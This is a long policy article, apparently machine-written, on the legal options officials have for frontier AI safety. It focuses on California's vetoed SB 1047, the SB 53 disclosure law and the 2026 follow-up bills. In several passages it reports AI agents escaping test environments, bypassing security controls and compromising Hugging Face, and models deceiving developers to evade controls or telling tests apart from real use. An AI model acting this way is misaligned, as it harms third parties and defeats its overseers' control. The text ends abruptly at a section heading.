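# What government officials can realistically do about frontier AI safety

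## The measures open to officials and the limits on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models can write text and code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading ones, and Meta, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with them. Because the standard for "most capable" keeps changing, lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, which is the number of training operations above which a rule applies. California uses 10^26 operations and the European Union uses 10^25.

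The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Frontier safety laws mostly address the first two, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, a large cyberattack, or a system that its developer can no longer control. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice build a biological weapon. Statutes call these dangers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own thresholds. California's are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Serious injury to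 more than 50 people also counts, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025).

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) recorded that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. In July OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials also worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same.

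Officials have to act on limited evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

### What each kind of official can do alone

A legislator can introduce a bill, argue for it and bring it back after a defeat. On 7 December 2026, California legislators Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Josh Becker introduced AB 1 and SB 27, which would go well beyond the state's existing law on frontier models. Neither bill binds anyone unless both chambers pass it and the governor accepts it. Persistence matters a good deal. After the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), a milder bill that became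 law.

Governors and presidents can sign or veto bills and direct their own agencies within existing law. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that in early December 2026, with weeks left as governor of California, Gavin Newsom was planning an order to let state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. A minister in a parliamentary system can usually do more, because the government also controls what the legislature votes on.

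An agency head cannot make new law but can use existing law quickly, and sometimes in private. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed and then lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models without a vote in Congress. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing it, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

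Diplomats can obtain joint declarations, shared scientific assessments and promises from companies that want to be included in the talks. None of these binds a developer until a government writes it into domestic law.

### The instruments, from the least binding to the most

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Legal authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute | Nothing, unless it chooses to share a model | A budget |
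| Voluntary agreement | Keep a promise it can abandon | The executive's ordinary power to make agreements |
| Published safety framework | Write one, publish it and follow it | A statute |
| Incident report | Notify an authority within a set time | A statute, or an existing power to demand information |
| Whistleblower protection | Refrain from punishing staff who report dangers | A statute |
| Audit | Open its practices to an outside body | A statute |
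| Liability | Pay for harm | A statute, or courts applying existing law on negligence |
| Procurement terms | Meet conditions in order to sell to government | The government's power as a buyer |
| Export controls | Obtain a licence before foreigners get access | An export statute |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or release | A new statute |
| Power to block or shut down | Stop training, use or release on order | A new statute, or a narrow use of export or emergency law |
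| Limits on compute | Keep training or research below a ceiling | A new statute |

Testing institutes are the cheapest measure. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both can evaluate models before they become widely available (pre-release testing), but only if they can get access to them. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sought to improve access by directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. One clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

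Disclosure rules make voluntary practices compulsory. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it identifies, tests for and reduces severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly by choice, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The law also requires developers to file incident reports with an authority when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Reports are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Reportable events include loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards.

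Disclosure alone does not establish that the published account is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement relies on press reports, staff tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. The remedy is independent verification, meaning assessment by a body outside the developer. Illinois became the first US state to require it when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dunne, 2026).

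Liability doesn't require inspectors because injured people bring the cases, but it applies after the harm has happened, and companies strongly resist it. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the industry association CCIA singled out a provision of New York's bill, which it read as making developers responsible for what third parties do with their models. Procurement terms meet less resistance but apply only to companies that want government contracts.

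A US president could not build a full licensing system for frontier AI without Congress, according to LawAI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which reviewed eleven groups of existing powers. Those powers do allow parts of such a system. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on training and safety tests. Export rules can cover software, but generally not software that its maker has already published without restriction, so openly released models fall outside them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registration of frontier models, a lighter step that would at least let a government know which models exist.

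The last two rows of the table are proposals in California. AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, and SB 27 would let the same office cap the computing power used for frontier research, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Both were still bills as of 8 December 2026, and the session's main work was due to start on 4 January 2027.

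This ranking follows legal form, which can understate the force of an informal request. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after the administration approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing without a statute. The think tank is a critic of the administration and is inferring OpenAI's motives. Still, a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product through a government letter will take a request more seriously.

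### What holds officials back

What officials can do depends first on their jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts California as one of only two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers, because so many have their headquarters there. Legislators in most other places can regulate sales and use but have little power over training runs. In the United States, federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. States could set stricter rules than the national one if it were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A draft bill circulating in Congress in December 2026 would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

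Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US House, Senate and president, and party systems create others, such as the partners in a coalition government. Each will reject any proposal it likes less than the existing law. The proposals they would all accept form what Tsebelis calls the winset, which tends to shrink as veto players multiply, move apart in their views or become more united internally. Whoever drafts the take-it-or-leave-it proposal chooses from that set, so drafting power matters most when the set is large. Tsebelis counts one veto player in Britain and many in the United States.

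Having many veto players can help a safety advocate as well as hinder one. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* sets out the usual view that such systems adapt slowly but commit more credibly, so a law that passes tends to last. Tsebelis adds that bureaucrats and judges become more active and independent where legislatures cannot act. The June letter to Anthropic fits that prediction rather well.

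American developers can also go to court, arguing that a rule compels or restricts speech, that an agency exceeded its powers, or that the state denied them due process or equal treatment.

Expertise and money are scarce almost everywhere. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) accept that companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so they defend a design in which companies write the safeguards and public bodies check them. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI, which suggests that government and AI companies recruit from the same pool of people. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had built institutions but were weaker in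 technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Officials at every level worry about driving the industry away or losing ground to China. Trump's June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the same concern led the federal government to oppose state frontier laws outright. Whether such laws drive developers away is an empirical question, but even a governor who doubts that they do may fear an opponent who says so.

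Officials also serve short terms, and their successors can reverse what they did by order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and his Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's rule on AI exports.

### Policy windows

Given all this, it is surprising that frontier AI laws pass at all. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in 1984, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, policy proposals that experts develop, and politics in the narrow sense of elections, lobbying and public mood. An accident or an election can open a policy window, a short period in which the three meet and a measure that could not have passed before can pass.

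Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the text has to be written beforehand. Many policy windows open, but most close unused. A shocking event does not guarantee a window, and Signé cites research finding that its effect depends on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

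Later scholars split the policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together, and in the decision window, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal. Veto players matter most in the decision window. AI bills often fail at this stage because they lack the votes, even when the hearing was full and everyone agreed that something must be done.

SB 27 shows how far the range of acceptable policy debate can shift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, judges that limits on research computing would have been well outside that range a year earlier. Legislators can now introduce such a bill, but whether it will pass is uncertain.

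### What "feasible" means

Officials use "not feasible" to mean anything from "unlawful" to "very unpopular with my colleagues". In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then give two tests, which Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

The binary test gives a yes or a no. An agent's action to bring about an outcome is feasible only if it is compatible with every hard constraint, one that nobody can breach anywhere, such as a law of physics. The scalar test gives degrees. Outcome A is more feasible for one agent than outcome B is for another if, given the soft constraints each faces, the first agent would more probably succeed on trying:

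P(A, given that X tries) > P(B, given that Y tries)

Soft constraints, such as budgets, party majorities and public mood, change with circumstances. A constitution is technically a soft constraint too, since people can amend it, but a governor with a year left in office should treat it as fixed. Almost all the instruments in the table are feasible to some degree, so it is more useful to compare how feasible they are than to ask whether they are feasible at all.

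Feasibility depends on who is acting and what office they hold, because it is assessed "given that X tries." A governor who could sign a bill but would rather not cannot call it infeasible for governors. For the legislator who wrote the bill, though, the governor's reluctance is a soft constraint like any other.

Hamlin thinks the definition shifts the difficulty to the meaning of "constraint" and "trying", and adds two points. The first is co-feasibility, which is whether measures are feasible together. AB 1 and SB 27, for example, might each be passable alone but not together if they draw on the same votes and goodwill. The second is that feasibility depends on current knowledge. A law that demands a reliable test for loss of control is not feasible while no such test exists, but research can change that. Funding a testing institute, the weakest instrument in the table, can therefore make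 stronger ones possible later.

How feasible a safety measure is depends on three practical tests. It has to be enacted, which means getting past the veto players while there is a political opening. It then has to survive challenges in court, from Congress and from the next administration. Finally, agencies have to be able to administer it with the staff they have and the evidence they can obtain. Officials tend to concentrate on enactment because it gets the most media attention, but a measure must pass all three tests to work. If a bill has an even chance of passing each test after passing the one before, it has a one-in-eight chance of having any effect.

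### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislator can push one of two bills this session. The strong bill has a 10% chance of passing and would reduce risk by 10 points on some scale. The weak bill has a 70% chance and would reduce risk by 3 points. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the example assumes that either law would survive challenge and work as intended.

The strong bill has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and the weak bill has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The strong bill would need a 21% chance of passing to match the weak one.

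With a second session, the strong law gets another attempt if the first bill fails, and that attempt succeeds with probability q. If the first bill passes, nothing further happens. Starting with the strong bill is then worth 1.0 + 0.9 × q × 10, and starting with the weak one is worth 2.1 + 0.3 × q × 10.

| Effect of failure on the next attempt | q | Strong bill first | Weak bill first |
|---|---|---|---|
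| Lowers the chance (allies give up, opponents organise) | 2% | 1.18 | 2.16 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10% | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Raises it (the fight builds a coalition) | 30% | 3.70 | 3.00 |

The answer changes when q passes about 18%. A legislator should lead with the strong bill if they expect its defeat to educate the public, but not if they expect it to frighten colleagues.

California's record doesn't fit either assumption neatly, because a weaker bill followed the defeat of SB 1047. If the legislator in the model falls back on the weak bill after any failure, with its usual 70% chance of passing, starting with the strong bill is worth slightly more (1.0 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 2.89) than starting with the weak one (2.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 3 = 2.73).

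Legislators may also strengthen a weak law later, as AB 1 would do by building on SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In the 30% row, a one-in-seven chance that legislators later raise the weak law to full strength would make the two strategies equal. But if Congress adopts the weak law as a federal ceiling, states will lose the power to improve on it.

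Delay changes the calculation most. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of both new California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If a law enacted a session late is worth half as much, and a weak law stays unchanged once passed, the weak bill is the better choice in every case above, including the one where defeat triples the chance of a later law.

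## California's vetoed safety bill and the disclosure law that followed

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions before training a frontier model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's weaker SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to follow the practices they describe. SB 53 was still California's main law on frontier models in December 2026.

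### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) at a cost above $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included similar damage from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

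Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against theft, build the means to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

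Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work). An incident would have counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the compute threshold each year.

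The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

Readers disagreed about how burdensome the bill was. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in 2024 that its requirements were "not onerous". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that most of the bill came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of the protocol requirements, but the bill also imposed a duty of reasonable care. A developer could follow its own protocol and still lose in court,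 because the protocol's quality was relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care but did not settle the question.

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to openly released models. The final text partly addressed this objection by applying the requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

### The campaign and the veto

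Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Hollywood actors and some AI developers also backed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support.

Opponents of the bill included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and trade groups such as Chamber of Progress. They said liability would crush small companies and misleadingly claimed that developers could go to jail for what others did with their products, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill.

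The bill still passed both chambers, 32–1 in the Senate in May 2024 and 48–15 in the Assembly in August, according to the count CalMatters (2024) reported at the time. But overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, so Wiener needed Newsom's agreement. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by cost and computing power, which he argued could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis"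 of what AI systems could do and that could keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's objections are in tension. If small models are dangerous, the remedy is a law that covers more models, but he also worried about burdening innovation in a state home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He asked for adaptability but did not mention that the bill already provided for annual updates to its compute threshold. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

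Still, Newsom rejected two arguments that would have ruled out any later bill: that there was no problem to solve, and that a state had no role in regulating technology that affected national security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, a position Wiener could hold him to the following year.

### The governor's own experts

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their task was to develop workable guardrails from an empirical study of frontier models and their risks.

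The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group found that evidence of two dangers had grown between those dates: that models would help novices with weapons of mass destruction, and that developers would lose control of their systems. The group did not endorse any bill, but it recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". It argued partly from the example of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge with policymakers and outside experts.

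SB 53's sponsors then explained how the bill matched the report, in a letter that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The bill required published safety frameworks, in line with the group's call for transparency about risks and safeguards, and a report with each new model, in line with its call for openness about testing before release. It created channels for both kinds of incident report the group had recommended, compulsory ones from developers and voluntary ones from users. The group had also pointed out that employees might see dangers that broke no existing law, and the bill protected staff who reported them.

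The report helped because Newsom had based his veto on a lack of evidence. Experts he had chosen, including one who had opposed SB 1047, told him that the evidence was growing and recommended specific measures. If he vetoed a bill that carried out those measures, he would be rejecting his own advisers' recommendations. The report also did not seriously discuss legal liability, as Transformer noted, which gave Wiener a respectable reason to leave out the part of SB 1047 that industry had fought hardest.

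The legislature needed less persuading than the governor. The Senate passed SB 53 with no votes against on 28 May 2025, before the final report existed. The report mattered most for Newsom's signature, but it was only one factor. Wiener's staff also negotiated the text with Newsom's administration, and public opinion favoured regulation. Newsom's ties to technology donors weighed against signing. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September at about 75%.

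### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties fall on these large developers.

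The law's definition of catastrophic risk adds conditions to the figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
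- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and declines in share value.

Every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The law sets no standard for any of this. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason.

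Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

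The 15-day incident reports go to the same office, but the 24-hour warnings of imminent danger go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The list of incidents is narrower than SB 1047's. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The main exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

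Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway.

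SB 53 also creates a group of 14 experts and representatives to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million. CalCompute was also in SB 1047 and was popular in both years. But SB 53 provided no money for it, and planning could start only after a separate appropriation.

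California's Department of Justice expected enforcement to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost.

### The late cuts

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the final text took shape in about two weeks at the end of the session. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what changed after the committee first approved the bill in July. The final text dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who finds something alarming is not protected.

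The final version also removed the attorney general's power, still in the July version, to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature each year from 2027, and any change needs a new bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor. This makes the law harder to update than SB 1047, even though Newsom vetoed that bill partly because he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology.

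SB 53 implements much of the working group's report but is weakest on verification. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but the final text dropped the bill's last remaining audit requirement. The final text also relies on a threshold based on developer size, which the group had warned against because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

The amendments of 5 September were large enough to send the bill back to committee, which passed it 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly approved it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

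### The same offence under each text

The table gives the most the state could collect in civil penalties from a developer that spends just over $100 million on the computing for one model and then breaks the law twice. The amount is just over $100 million because SB 1047 covered only models costing more than that.

| Violation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First, causing harm or an imminent threat | $10 million (10%) | $1 million |
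| Second, causing harm or an imminent threat | $30 million (30%) | $1 million |
| Both together | $40 million | $2 million |
| A missing document, with no harm or threat | No penalty based on compute | $1 million |
| Any violation, if the developer's revenue is $500 million or less | Same as above | None |

SB 1047's maximum for the two harmful violations is 20 times SB 53's, and the gap widens with the size of the model. For a training run costing $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for the second, while SB 53 allows $1 million for each. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face it. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so a company with many separate breaches could owe more, but it would take 40 breaches to reach $40 million.

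SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can act before any harm occurs, as soon as a large developer fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. That makes the penalty easier to use, though it may do little to deter a company with billions in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but the civil penalty does not apply to them.

### Where the companies stood

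Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. In a letter to the legislature, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

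OpenAI did not endorse the bill. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI wanted fewer bills rather than harmonised rules, since it had never set out principles for federal regulation.

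After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In August, Meta had launched a political fund in California that Transformer described as an effort to discourage AI regulation. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms were taking no position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

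Trade groups made most of the public arguments against the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They complained that it ignored risky models from small companies, endangered trade secrets and could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

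### Did industry get what it wanted?

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying had weakened the law, and KQED made the same charge in its headline. Much supports this claim. Liability, audits and penalties tied to compute were gone, and much of what remained was already common practice among the companies the law covered. But Wiener made no amendments after 5 September, so the requests still open then can be compared with the final text.

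| What industry asked for | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance (OpenAI) | Allows the state to accept a federal standard for incident reports only, if it is about as strict or stricter |
| At least 60 days to correct a violation (trade groups) | Allows no such period |
| Leave whistleblowers to existing law (trade groups) | Adds protection for safety staff at frontier developers |
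| No need to justify redactions (trade groups) | Requires a justification |
| Focus on material failures, not paperwork errors (trade groups) | Covers missing documents too, with the penalty depending on severity |

Industry won most of what it wanted on enforcement, but SB 53 still imposes binding duties. Before the law, a company could ignore its own safety framework, and now it can face a penalty for doing so. Published frameworks may also matter in lawsuits over harm, because they could help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care. That would restore a little of the liability that Wiener gave up, although SB 53 itself creates none.

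Wiener defended the compromise at the hearing on 11 September, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) transcribes. He called the bill "very light touch" but "impactful". He argued that a disaster without any rules in place would provoke a reaction that really could stifle innovation. He also said that the law would not put Californian companies at a disadvantage, because it applies to any developer doing business in the state. He would have preferred a single federal law but did not expect one soon, since Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

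His case is strongest on the politics. SB 1047 had produced no law, and the Assembly had not come close to the votes for an override. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which had much higher penalties, but in September 2025 the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. A signed disclosure law gave California something to enforce and other states a text to copy.

It is unclear whether Wiener had to give up so much. The audits would not have started until 2030, and the Assembly committee had approved the bill 10–0 with the audits still in it. Newsom's administration took part in the talks that produced the final amendments, so dropping the audits may have been one of his conditions for signing. Illinois enacted an audit requirement the following July, but Newsom might still have rejected one in 2025.

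The defence is weakest on the frameworks. Anthropic argued that the law would stop competition from eroding safety, but SB 53 lets a company lower its own standards as long as it does so publicly. The law therefore depends on somebody noticing and objecting. Some of the information critics would need is confidential, including the quarterly summaries on internal use and the incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature yearly reports on incidents, but these will be aggregated and will not identify the companies involved.

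## California's move towards mandatory standards in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By November, Governor Newsom was recommending outside testing and a shutdown power, both close to what he had vetoed in SB 1047 in 2024. In December, legislators introduced bills that went further than SB 1047. None of these proposed mandatory standards had become law by 9 December 2026, but California had enacted two laws on the outside assessment of AI systems.

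### SB 53's first year

SB 53's publishing duties were the easier part of the law, because releasing a safety framework was already common practice among the leading companies. The law doesn't say how much detail a framework needs. In a November 2026 study, Ziosi and co-authors list this among the questions California still has to settle, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident information.

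Incident reporting went worse. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports developers filed, because the reports are confidential and the first official summary is not due until 2027. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), nobody can say with confidence that any of the year's best-known failures met SB 53's reporting threshold, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose it.

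The doubt arises because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and agents that break into another company's servers may not cause either. Lawyers could also argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 1047's wider test of increased risk, but the developer would have found it much harder to stay silent under that test.

Ziosi and co-authors argue that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and better preparation for recursive self-improvement. They defend SB 53 as a first step, but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". One of them, Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose advice shaped the law, so the criticism comes from supporters of the approach.

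### The escaped agents and the official response

Dozens of incidents in 2026 involved AI models that escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports at least 80 cyber incidents. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that in the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents coordinated and bypassed security controls. She said the scale shocked people even by the standards of AI safety research.

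Attorney General Rob Bonta responded by suing OpenAI, which he could do without a vote. He filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal claim that lets a government act against conduct endangering the community at large. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of failing to disclose the incidents promptly. These allegations were still untested in early December.

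The suit shows that a state can use existing law to respond to a new kind of accident. Bonta said that new technology does not put the people behind it "above the law", as White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. But a nuisance case can take years, and a judge must decide after the fact what precautions a developer should have taken, which is awkward when the legislature has never set any. Bonta's office now sponsors AB 1 and SB 27, and he presents SB 27 as a way to deal with the problems underlying his case.

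Legislators cited the incidents as evidence that SB 53 was too narrow, and Newsom used them to justify new orders to his agencies. This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, because the cause of the Hugging Face attack was clear, the victim was a known company, and advocates had text from 2024 for audits, shutdown plans and wider incident reporting.

### What Newsom could order alone

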